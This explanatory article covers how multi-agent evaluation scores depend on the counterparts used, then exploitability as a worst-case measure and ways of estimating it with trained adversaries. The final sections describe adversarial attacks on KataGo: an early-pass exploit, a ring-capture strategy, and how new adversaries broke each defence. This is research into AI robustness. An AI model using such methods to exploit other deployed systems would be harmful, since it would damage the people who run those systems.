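# Exploitability and worst-case counterparts as population-independent measures of multi-agent behaviour

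## How a score comes to depend on the counterparts

Multi-agent evaluation tests AI agents in settings where the outcome also depends on what other agents do, such as card games, negotiations or joint tasks. Testers usually have an agent play with or against a set of other agents and average its results, but a different set can give a different average. Worst-case measures try to avoid this by rating an agent on how it does when the others behave as badly for it as the rules allow, so that nobody has to choose the other agents. The best known of these measures is exploitability, a standard tool in research on poker programs. In two-player games of pure conflict, it gives a number that depends only on the agent. It is much less clear what measure could do this when players can also help each other, or when there are more than two.

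In game theory, a game consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a numerical payoff for each player at every possible outcome. A policy is a complete rule for how an agent acts in every situation of a game. It may involve chance, as when a poker player bluffs one time in ten. A counterpart is any other agent in the game, whether opponent, partner or neither, and a profile is a list of policies, one for each player. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) write the expected payoff of player *i* as *v<sub>i</sub>(π)*, where *π* is the whole profile. A single policy has no expected payoff until the other players' policies are specified.

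Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain equals the other's loss, as when two friends play poker for money. In a common-payoff game, everyone receives the same payoff. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are in roughly that position, since either both get it down or neither does. In a general-sum game, payoffs need not add up to a constant, so players can gain or lose together and still prefer different outcomes. When two people haggle over a used car, for example, both gain from a sale, but the buyer wants a lower price than the seller does.

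### The same policy against different opponents

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, scoring 1 for a win, -1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, its rock wins half the rounds and its paper loses a quarter, so it averages +0.25. Against one who always plays paper, its rock loses half the rounds and its scissors wins a quarter, so it averages -0.25. Against one who always plays rock, it breaks even. If its opponents play scissors a fraction *s* of the time and paper a fraction *p*, the policy averages 0.25(*s* − *p*).

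A tester who recruits mostly scissors players will therefore report that the half-rock policy wins, while one who recruits mostly paper players will report that it loses. Playing more rounds won't resolve the disagreement, because sampling error isn't the cause. The choice of opponents also affects how policies rank. A policy that plays the three moves equally often has an expected score of exactly 0 against every opponent, so it ranks below the half-rock policy against mostly scissors players and above it against mostly paper players. Timbers and colleagues note that head-to-head matches in general yield only a relative ranking, and that its order can change with the population of agents.

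### Dependence in current AI evaluations

The Concordia contest, part of the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested language-model agents in general-sum games, which AI researchers often call mixed-motive. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted a final agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the scaffolding, the code that controls the model's input and memory before it acts.

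The agents played in five text worlds: merchants haggling over fruit, friends choosing a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, village elders negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing short dilemmas. In "resident" scenarios, most of the players were copies of the tested agent, and the rest were background players written by the organisers. "Visitor" scenarios reversed the proportions. Raw scores were not comparable between scenarios, so the organisers ranked the agents by Elo, the chess rating system that turns pairwise results into one number.

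On 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, the agent in2ai_megamind came first with a rating of 1588, and the baseline rational_agent came sixteenth with 1477. The organisers then had the five best submissions and the baseline play with one another. in2ai_megamind finished last of the six with 1433, behind the baseline with 1459. The agent taehun_cgcal, fourth in the earlier ranking, won with 1561.

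Some of this may be chance. Only 26 points separated the top five in the earlier ranking, the ratings have no error bars, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is noisy when the gaps are small. The ranking also depends on the rule used to combine results. Three voting methods, applied to the same final round, put megamind fourth and above the baseline. But Elo and all three voting methods ranked taehun_cgcal first in that round, whereas the five rules that the organisers tried on the earlier phase placed it anywhere from second to thirteenth.

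Melting Pot, an older contest in the same tradition for agents trained by trial and error, tested entries from 23 teams in 51 unseen scenarios, each an environment with a fixed background population. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, found that the top entries were more likely to score highly in scenarios that did not require cooperation, and that some lower-scoring entries had stronger cooperative abilities. The winning team had hard-coded its policy for particular environments. A set with more scenarios that required cooperation could well have ranked the entries differently.

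A score depends even more on the counterparts when the agent reacts to them, because they then shape its behaviour as well as its payoff. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 language models play 38 standard games. These included the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player earns more in any one round by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Across the cooperation games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 92.8 per cent of the rounds after its opponent had cooperated and in 4.5 per cent of those after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 84 per cent of the time with an opponent that cooperates nine times in ten, and about 13 per cent of the time with one that cooperates one time in ten. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, so it would cooperate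 between 1 and 2 per cent of the time with either opponent.

Affonso reports overall cooperation rates of 71.5 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5 Nano's rate depends almost entirely on the model itself, while Opus 4.6's depends in good part on its opponents. Opus 4.6 would have the higher rate with any mix of opponents, but the size of the gap would change. It would cooperate between four and five times as often as GPT-5 Nano with opponents who always defect, and more than forty times as often with opponents who always cooperate. The models also did not all face the same opponents. Nine frontier models, including Opus 4.6, played only against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, while the other 16 also played each other.

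An agent's score can depend on its partners even when they all share the same interests. In *POPGEN*, Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026) trained "cooperators", agents meant to work with partners they have never met. They scored each cooperator with the partners from its own training and with held-out partners, which were four hand-written scripts per game. In one game, Overcooked, two chefs share a kitchen and a common reward for loading onions into a pot, cooking them and serving the soup. Cooperators from all five training methods earned less reward in Overcooked with the held-out partners. The table shows the two methods that did best with those partners. CoMeDi builds training partners with mutually incompatible habits. PopPlay uses training partners that a language model first describes in words and then writes as code.

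| Partner in Overcooked | PopPlay | CoMeDi |
|---|---|---|
| Own training partners (average) | 212 | 313 |
| Held-out: only loads the pot | 36 | 11 |
| Held-out: loads the pot and starts it | 341 | 81 |
| Held-out: fetches a dish and serves | 53 | 141 |
| Held-out: waits at the pot, then serves | 53 | 112 |
| Held-out partners (average) | 121 | 86 |

CoMeDi scores higher with training partners, but PopPlay scores higher with held-out ones. PopPlay's lead depends on one scripted partner, which loads the pot and starts it. Without that partner, the held-out averages would be about 47 for PopPlay and 88 for CoMeDi. Adding two extra copies of the partner that fetches a dish and serves would also put CoMeDi ahead, by 105 to 98. The partner matters because loading onions made up 68 per cent of the subtasks that the CoMeDi cooperator completed, which helps a partner who serves but does little for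 one who is also loading the pot.

Each average comes from five training runs, and results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 59 for PopPlay's held-out score and 31 for CoMeDi's. Each method also has its own training partners, so the top row of the table compares agents that played with different partners. The drop also doesn't appear in every game. In a game where two agents had to agree on a meeting point, PopPlay did slightly better with held-out partners (1.70) than with its training partners (1.64).

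### What population-independence requires

A score is population-independent if it depends only on the policy and the game, not on which counterparts the evaluator has collected. Two laboratories that had never exchanged an agent would then get the same score for the same policy, apart from sampling error. Several weaker properties are sometimes mistaken for population independence.

The weakest requirement is that a score should not change when an exact copy of an existing policy joins the collection. Ratings that meet it are called clone-invariant. A plain average is not clone-invariant. The half-rock policy averages 0 against one scissors player and one paper player, but about +0.08 when a second scissors player is added. The lowest score over the collection is clone-invariant because a copy adds no new result. Tešić and colleagues say that ratings built on game-theoretic equilibrium are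 similarly unaffected by redundant policies.

A clone-invariant score can still change when the evaluator adds a new counterpart that isn't a clone. With a rock player and a scissors player in the collection, the half-rock policy's lowest score is 0, and adding a paper player lowers it to -0.25. The worst-partner reward that Teiletche and colleagues report for their cooperators has the same weakness. In Overcooked it averages 31 for PopPlay and 11 for CoMeDi, and a fifth script could lower either figure. A stronger requirement is that adding a counterpart never changes the score. If that holds for every collection, the score does not depend on the collection. Two evaluators could then pool their counterparts without changing either one's score, and since the pooled scores are the same, the separate scores must already have been equal.

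Even then, someone may have chosen the counterparts by setting a rule instead of listing them. Suppose an evaluator takes the worst case over all opponents who play paper at most one time in five. The half-rock policy then scores -0.05, however many players anyone collects. If the rule allows paper two times in five, the score is -0.10. A worst-case measure searches a set of counterparts called its admissible set, which the evaluator chose in this example. To meet the definition, the admissible set must contain everything the rules of the game permit, or else follow from the game in some way that leaves the evaluator no discretion. The half-rock policy then scores -0.25, and the policy that plays the three moves equally often scores 0.

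A scale that gave every policy a zero would not depend on the counterparts, but it would be useless. The score must also distinguish good policies from bad ones. Even with such a score, the evaluator still chooses the game.

### Why safety evaluation wants such a number

A developer testing a model before release cannot know which agents the model will meet afterwards, and many of those agents do not exist yet. If the score depends on which counterparts are used in the test, a lenient set can let a model pass, by design or by accident, and results from two laboratories or two different years are hard to compare. A rule that attaches obligations to a score also needs that score not to change when another company releases a new agent. Tešić and colleagues hold that a capability is an intrinsic property of a system and should not change with the mix of tasks in the test. The same reasoning applies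 to the mix of counterparts.

Anthropic and OpenAI both set thresholds largely by what a model or system can do. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, covers AI systems that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons. Another applies once the company's models could fully substitute for its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three "areas of frontier capability". OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels. High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability could introduce new ones. The company applies these levels to individual models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could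 not rule out critical cyber capabilities in one upcoming model, Astra.

Some thresholds depend on more than the developer's own system. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, so it depends partly on deployment. Its research threshold can also be triggered by a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase, and that pace is a fact about the world more than about any one model. Still, developers mostly have to establish facts about their own systems. A comparable threshold for bargaining or collusion would need a score that likewise describes the system itself, and an average over whichever agents the testers had available would not do so, because it would also depend on those agents.

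## Exploitability in two-player zero-sum games

In two-player zero-sum games, a policy's exploitability depends only on the policy and the game, so an evaluator doesn't need a collection of opponents to work it out. Exploitability is the difference between the most that any policy could guarantee and the least that this policy can earn. The idea rests on the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928.

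### Best responses and the value of a game

Let *u*(*x*, *y*) be the first player's expected payoff when the first player uses policy *x* and the second uses *y*. Because the game is zero-sum, the second player's payoff is −*u*(*x*, *y*). A best response is a policy that maximizes a player's expected payoff given the other players' policies. A best response to *y* is therefore an *x* that maximizes *u*(*x*, *y*), and a best response to *x* is a *y* that minimizes it. A pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing policy alone.

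Roth (2017) works through an election game in *Zero Sum Games and the MinMax Theorem*. The first candidate campaigns on either the economy or society, and the second on either morality or tax cuts. The table gives the first candidate's payoffs.

| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 3 | −1 |
| Society | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the first candidate has to announce a theme before the second chooses one. The second candidate answers "economy" with tax cuts and "society" with morality, so the first can guarantee a payoff of no more than −1. If the second candidate has to announce first instead, tax cuts is the better choice, and it limits the first candidate's payoff to 1. Having to announce first therefore seems to be a serious handicap.

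The handicap disappears once the candidates can randomise. If the first candidate picks the economy with probability 3/7 and society with probability 4/7, the average payoff is exactly 1/7 against either theme. If the second picks morality with probability 2/7 and tax cuts with probability 5/7, the first candidate again averages exactly 1/7, whichever theme the first candidate chooses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem extends this to every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions:

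max<sub>x</sub> min<sub>y</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = min<sub>y</sub> max<sub>x</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = *V*

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the least the second player can hold the first player to. Both sides equal *V*, the value of the game, which is 1/7 in the election game and 0 in rock-paper-scissors. Some games with infinitely many actions have no value because the two sides differ.

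Roth proves the theorem by supposing that the right side is larger than the left and deriving a contradiction from repeated play. The second player uses a learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best single action in hindsight, while the first player plays a best response in every round. The first player's average payoff is then at least the right side. But some single action would have held the first player's average play to the left side or less, and the second player's average loss is almost as low as that action's. After enough rounds, the first player's average payoff would therefore have to be below the right side, which is a contradiction, so the two sides are equal.

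### A score for each policy

Cloud, Wang and Kerr (2022), in *Anticipatory Fictitious Play*, define a policy's exploitability as the difference between the value of the game and the policy's worst-case payoff. For the two players, this comes to:

*e*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) = *V* − min<sub>y</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*)

*e*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) = max<sub>x</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) − *V*

The half-rock policy averages −0.25 against its worst opponent, who always plays paper. The value of the game is 0, so the policy's exploitability is 0.25. This number doesn't depend on which population a tester recruits, because the minimum is over every policy the rules allow, including those nobody has built. Always playing rock has an exploitability of 1, and playing the three moves equally often has an exploitability of 0.

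The equilibrium gap, which the literature calls NashConv, starts from a pair of policies instead. It adds up what each player could gain by changing its own policy alone:

gap(*x*, *y*) = [max<sub>x′</sub> *u*(*x′*, *y*) − *u*(*x*, *y*)] + [*u*(*x*, *y*) − min<sub>y′</sub> *u*(*x*, *y′*)]

The term *u*(*x*, *y*) is the only one that involves both policies at once, and it cancels. Subtracting *V* from what remains and adding it back gives:

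gap(*x*, *y*) = [max<sub>x′</sub> *u*(*x′*, *y*) − *V*] + [*V* − min<sub>y′</sub> *u*(*x*, *y′*)] = *e*<sub>2</sub>(*y*) + *e*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)

The gap of a pair is thus the sum of two numbers, each depending on only one player's policy. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a thesis partly on learning in games, splits the gap the same way for games with many moves.

Only the sum of the players' gains splits in this way, not each gain separately. Suppose the half-rock policy meets an opponent who always plays rock. Both average 0. The half-rock player could gain 1 by switching to paper, and the opponent could gain 0.25 by switching to paper, so the gap is 1.25. Now suppose the opponent always plays scissors. The half-rock player averages 0.25 and could gain 0.75 by always playing rock, while the opponent could gain 0.5 by always playing paper. Both gains have changed, but they still add up to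 1.25, because always playing scissors is as exploitable as always playing rock.

The result depends on three facts about these games:

- **The payoffs are opposed.** Otherwise *u*(*x*, *y*) would not cancel, and part of the gap would belong to the pair.
- **The value is unique.** *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) gives this as the reason why the gap decomposes. Any constant would split the sum, but only with *V* is each term zero for the best policies and never negative.
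- **Equilibrium policies are interchangeable.** If (*x*, *y*) and (*x′*, *y′*) are both equilibria, so are (*x*, *y′*) and (*x′*, *y*).

Osborne and Rubinstein (2001) prove in *Zero Sum Games* that equilibria are interchangeable. They show that, where an equilibrium exists, the equilibria are exactly the pairs in which each player's policy has the highest guaranteed payoff, a condition each player can meet without knowing the other's choice. As Cloud and colleagues point out, this lets one call a single policy a "Nash strategy" in a two-player zero-sum game, whereas in general only a whole profile can be an equilibrium. If two laboratories compute different equilibria of the same poker game, the first-player policy from either laboratory is still optimal against the second-player policy from the other.

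### Agents that play both seats

In poker, one player acts before the other, so a complete agent has a policy for each seat, and researchers usually score the two together. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) halve the equilibrium gap of the agent's two policies. The result is what a best-responding opponent would win per game on average if it took each seat half the time, so any advantage one seat has over the other cancels out.

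As a result, published figures can differ by a factor of two. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) and *StratFormer* (2026) also use half the gap, but *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) uses the word exploitability for the whole gap. For random play in Leduc poker, a very small poker game that researchers use as a test case, *BluffJAX* (2026) reports an exploitability of 2.3736, which would be 4.7472 if it were the whole gap.

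### Why the opponent's motive does not matter

A hostile counterpart minimises the tested agent's payoff regardless of its own, while a self-interested counterpart maximises its own payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game, both behave the same way, because the counterpart's payoff is −*u* when the tested agent's is *u*, so maximising one minimises the other. Osborne and Rubinstein give two interpretations of a player who chooses the policy with the highest guaranteed payoff. The player may be assuming the worst, or may expect the opponent to respond in its own best interest.

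Timbers and colleagues define a best response as a policy that maximises its own player's payoff, and they also call this policy the worst-case opponent. The most damaging opponent in a two-player zero-sum game is therefore one who wants to win and knows how the agent plays, which makes the worst case plausible.

A policy can have several best responses. For example, every policy is a best response to the one that plays rock, paper and scissors equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, all best responses give the tested agent the same score, because each earns the counterpart the same amount *m* and leaves the agent with −*m*. An evaluator can therefore use whichever best response the software finds first. In other games the choice can matter, and *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) distinguishes optimistic tie-breaking, in which the counterpart picks the best response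 that is best for the other player, from pessimistic tie-breaking, in which it picks the one that is worst for that player.

### What exploitability adds to match results

*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports exploitability because a brittle agent can score well against fixed opponents by taking advantage of their quirks, yet still be easy for other opponents to beat.

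A match and a worst-case test can rank two agents in opposite orders. Timbers and colleagues compared two versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, which differed in how they learned to evaluate positions in Go. One version, MSE, won only 23.25 per cent of its games against the other, TD25. Go is too large to calculate exploitability exactly, so they trained an adversary against each version instead. By the end of training, the adversaries won roughly 20 per cent of their games against MSE and 40 per cent against TD25. This suggests that MSE was less exploitable than TD25, although a better adversary might win more often against either.

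Even a match against a near-perfect opponent can miss most of an agent's weaknesses, because an equilibrium policy isn't designed to exploit them. Schmid and colleagues describe such a policy as playing "perfect defence". It does not lose on average to any opponent when it plays both seats, and it can win if the opponent makes mistakes. But it does not gain from every mistake. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it only breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, although always playing paper would win every time.

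### Policies that exploitability cannot tell apart

A score can be independent of the population and still be a poor measure of skill. In Leduc poker, an agent that folds every hand has an exploitability of 1, because it loses the one-chip ante each time and no opponent can make it lose more. That is less than half the exploitability of an agent that plays at random. It is also close to the 1.01 of a policy produced by seven iterations of CFR+, an algorithm that gradually approaches an equilibrium, although Timbers and colleagues found that a learning adversary had a harder time exploiting the CFR+ policy.

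The problem is worse in chess and Go, where the lowest possible payoff is −1, for losing every game. Suppose a chess program always makes the same move in the same position, and that it makes a losing mistake in some position an opponent can steer it into. An opponent who knows the program can then win every game this way. Even if the program beats every human player, its guaranteed payoff is −1, the same as that of a program that resigns on the first move, so both are maximally exploitable. The same is true of any agent that some opponent can beat every time, however hard that opponent is to find.

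Policies can also tie at an exploitability of 0. Dark Hex is a board game in which the players cannot see each other's pieces. Rudolph and colleagues calculate that on a three-by-three board its value to the first player is 1, the payoff for a certain win. Perfect play by the first player therefore beats every second-player policy. All second-player policies do equally badly against a best response, so they all have an exploitability of 0. An agent's exploitability in this game depends only on how it plays as first player.

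Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, about training methods that build a pool of policies for each player. In their example, one player's pool contains rock, paper and scissors, and the other's contains only rock. The usual procedure selects the policies that do best in the game between the two pools, which here are always paper and always rock. Each of these policies has an exploitability of 1, even though the first player could play perfectly by mixing the policies in its pool.

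Population effectivity scores a pool of policies by the payoff that its best mixture can guarantee against every possible opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a pool with all three moves scores 0 and a pool with only rock scores −1. The score is still a worst case over all opponents, so it doesn't depend on which opponents anyone has collected. Unlike exploitability, which rates the policy that actually plays, population effectivity rates what a developer could build from the pool.

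In practice, the ties matter less in some games than in others. According to Rudolph and colleagues, agents with low but positive exploitability tend to win reliably in complex games. When all exploitability scores are close to the maximum, match results still provide information that exploitability does not. Timbers and colleagues treat the two measures as complementary.

### Exact exploitability in current research

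The largest comparison so far, by Rudolph and colleagues (ICLR 2026), covers games with hidden information, such as poker. Ordinary learning algorithms can cycle in these games, much as a rock-paper-scissors player who switches from rock to paper gives the opponent a reason to switch to scissors. Over the past decade, researchers therefore built more elaborate algorithms on game-theoretic methods that provably approach an equilibrium. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy in the direction that raises its expected reward, would do just as well if tuned properly.

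Earlier evidence could not settle this. Exact exploitability was mostly available for tiny games such as Leduc, where success means getting a handful of situations almost exactly right. In larger games researchers relied on matches, and different papers used different opponents. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in about 30 to 90 seconds for five larger games:

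- Liar's Dice, with two five-sided dice per player
- Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's moves
- Dark Hex on a three-by-three board
- "abrupt" versions of Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and Dark Hex, in which a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn

Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, meaning situations as they appear to the player who has to act.

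They compared seven algorithms. PPO, PPG and MMD are general-purpose policy-gradient methods. NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER each adapt a different game-theoretic method, and R-NaD is a less standard policy-gradient method designed for such games. For every algorithm in every game, they tried 50 settings with three training runs each, then trained each of the five best settings ten more times. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 hours of processor time.

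None of the four specialised algorithms outperformed the general-purpose ones. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. PSRO did badly in most games, although it sometimes found an exact equilibrium in Dark Hex. NFSP and R-NaD occasionally matched the general-purpose methods but usually did worse. Exploitability and the results of matches between the trained agents showed much the same pattern in these games, unlike for the two versions of AlphaZero in Go.

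The result is good evidence against dismissing the simpler methods, but it doesn't show that they are better in general. Four of the five games are similar, and the comparison includes only one version of each game-theoretic approach, several of which have many variants. Training stopped after 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms were still improving. Rudolph and colleagues also tuned algorithms they expected to lose, which is why they published their settings and every run. Anyone who thinks better tuning would make PSRO competitive can train it, compute its exploitability and compare the figure with theirs, without needing their agents.

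Researchers have begun to build on this approach. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a new algorithm, VRPO, achieves exploitability more than 15 per cent lower than every algorithm it was compared with, in games over 10,000 times the size of Leduc. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that the games of Rudolph and colleagues require little exploration, and offers a benchmark of longer games in which rewards are harder to find. Comparing algorithms by exploitability avoids the need to choose opponents, but the choice of games can still favour one algorithm.

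All of these figures depend on searching the whole game. Full-size no-limit poker and Go are far too large for that, with roughly 10<sup>160</sup> and 10<sup>170</sup> decision points. A strategy's exploitability in these games is still well defined, but nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers estimate it by searching for an opponent that wins as much as possible against the strategy.

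## Estimating the worst case by training an adversary

In Leduc poker, a program can calculate an exact best response in about 30 microseconds. Timbers and colleagues call the calculation barely feasible in two-player limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed and there are about 10<sup>14</sup> decision points. In no-limit hold'em and Go, it is infeasible.

Evaluators can instead train an adversary by trial and error, provided that the tested policy stays fixed. To the adversary, a fixed opponent is part of the environment, because its moves are chance events with set probabilities, like the deal of the cards. The adversary therefore has a single-agent problem, which is to find the actions that earn the most on average. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is a standard method for such problems. The optimal policy in this environment is a best response to the tested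 policy.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

In a large game, nobody can tell whether training has reached the optimum. Suppose it produces an adversary *y′* against the tested policy *x*. Since *y′* is only one of the policies an opponent could use, it cannot do more damage than the worst of them:

min<sub>y</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) ≤ *u*(*x*, *y′*)

*V* − *u*(*x*, *y′*) ≤ *V* − min<sub>y</sub> *u*(*x*, *y*) = *e*<sub>1</sub>(*x*)

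The left side of the second line is the estimate, and the right side is the true exploitability. They are equal only if *y′* is a best response. A poor adversary therefore makes the tested policy look safer than it is, and the proof doesn't bound the error. The inequality applies to expected payoffs, so luck over a finite number of games can push the measured estimate above the true exploitability. The evaluator doesn't need to know *V* if the agent plays both seats equally often.

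### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced local best response, a poker adversary that needs no training and little computation. It keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the tested program might hold. After each of the program's actions, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have taken that action with that hand, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It has no access to the program's actual cards, but it can query what the program would do with any hand.

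It chooses an action by looking one step ahead. It assumes that the program may fold at once, and that otherwise nobody bets again before the players show their cards. It then takes the action with the highest expected winnings under that assumption, or folds if every other action would lose money.

Lisý and Bowling tested programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. The table gives the adversary's winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets. A program that folded every hand would lose 750.

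| What the adversary may do | Slumbot | Act1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, in all four rounds | 522 | 407 |
| Use 56 bet sizes, in all four rounds | 763 | 2,429 |
| Use 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds only | 3,763 | 3,302 |
| Bet the size of the pot or everything, in the last two rounds only | 4,020 | 2,597 |

According to the second row, Slumbot is about as exploitable as a program that always folds, and according to the last row, it is more than five times as exploitable as that program. The adversary does better when it has to wait, because it otherwise bets before it has learned much about its opponent's hand. Extra options could never reduce the winnings of a true best response.

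Which program looks more exploitable depends on the settings. Act1 loses three times as much as Slumbot in the second row and less than Slumbot in the other three. Comparing two lower bounds cannot establish Lisý and Bowling's claim that Act1 is the least exploitable program in their experiments.

Local best response can also miss a weakness altogether. Against a program that distinguished every combination of cards but considered only a few bet sizes, it lost 536 per hand when limited to the same bets, although a full best response with that limit would have won 90. When local best response could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 per hand.

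### A learned best response

Looking one step ahead and assuming no more bets is a rule of thumb for poker, and it isn't obvious what would replace it in other games. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with a deeper search and a neural network, in a method called ISMCTS-BR. Before each move, the adversary works out the exact probabilities of the other side's hidden cards, as local best response does. It then plays out many possible continuations:

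1. It draws a set of hidden cards according to those probabilities.
2. At its own turns, it tries moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried.
3. At the tested agent's turns, it draws a move from the agent's own policy.
4. When it reaches a position that is new to the search, the network estimates the final result.

The adversary usually plays the move that the search tried most often. The network then learns to predict the result of the game and the search's choices, which improves the next search. The adversary needs access to the tested agent's policy throughout, and the possible hidden cards must be few enough to list. Each experiment in the final version of the paper used about 128 specialised chips to play games and four more to train the network.

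Timbers and colleagues checked the method on policies whose exploitability they could calculate. In seven small games, it found between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of the exploitability of policies from a short run of CFR+. The results for three crude strategies in limit hold'em are less reassuring. The table gives the equilibrium gap in big blinds per game, with estimates from the 2020 preprint and the final version, published at IJCAI in 2022.

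| Tested strategy | True value | Local best response | ISMCTS-BR, preprint | ISMCTS-BR, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| Random play | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 | 7.96 |

In the preprint, the learned adversary finds 69 per cent of the maximum possible winnings against a player who always calls, while local best response finds 99 per cent. Local best response assumes that nobody bets again, which describes that opponent perfectly. Exploiting random play requires planning several moves ahead, and local best response finds 65 per cent of the maximum there, compared with 99 per cent for the learned adversary.

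Neither method is better in every case, and the learned adversary's results also vary. Between the two versions of the paper, its estimate for always calling rose to 97 per cent of the true value, while its estimate for random play fell to 90 per cent. An evaluator can run several adversaries and keep the highest estimate, but this is still a lower bound, and without the true values nobody could tell how far it falls short.

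The table has no such column for Slumbot. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 thousandths of a big blind per hand from a reconstruction of Slumbot. That is more than local best response won when both methods could bet in every round, but less than a third of the 4,020 it won by waiting until later rounds to bet.

An adversary's training can fail without any sign that it has failed. In Go, the adversaries that trained against AlphaZero at full strength from the start won 20 and 40 per cent of their games against two versions of it. When the adversary started against an AlphaZero that barely searched and then faced gradually stronger settings, its win rate rose to around 90 per cent. In chess, according to the preprint, an adversary beat an early version of AlphaZero but could not beat later ones, probably because it never won a game against them and so had no success to learn from. The chess program was not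 especially strong, since it could beat the standard program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher.

### Adversaries against KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained adversaries against it with what they call grey-box access. Each adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary started from random weights and played first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against versions that searched more. During its search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

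The first adversary took 20.4 GPU-days to train, or 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

A second adversary, trained against the repaired program for 2,223 GPU-days, gets KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, already a superhuman setting, and 72 per cent of 50 games when it examined ten million. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, so a rating based on ordinary matches would have placed KataGo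 far above all other players, including this adversary.

### Defences, and the adversaries that broke them

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary then won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. After another 1,155 GPU-days of training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network.

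Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks and added two of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the vulnerability came from KataGo's type of network. The table shows how new adversaries performed against each defence. The training compute listed for each adversary includes that of any earlier adversary it started from, and "search" is the number of positions the defended program examined per move.

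| Defended program | Adversary's training cost, as a share of the program's | Search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The vision transformer's figure is high because its own training was short. All but one of these adversaries used some version of the ring. The exception, which beat the December 2023 network, made KataGo give away two stones for no reason and then used a rule against repeating positions to stop it from recovering.

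The defences stopped the attacks that the programs had trained against, and made new ones harder to develop or less reliable, especially when the program searched a lot. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful new attack on every program they defended. KataGo's developer, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this work on the forum LessWrong, explains why the adversaries reveal little about the weaknesses that remain. There are an enormous number of ring positions, and an adversary settles on the first one or two weaknesses that work because it has no incentive to look for others.

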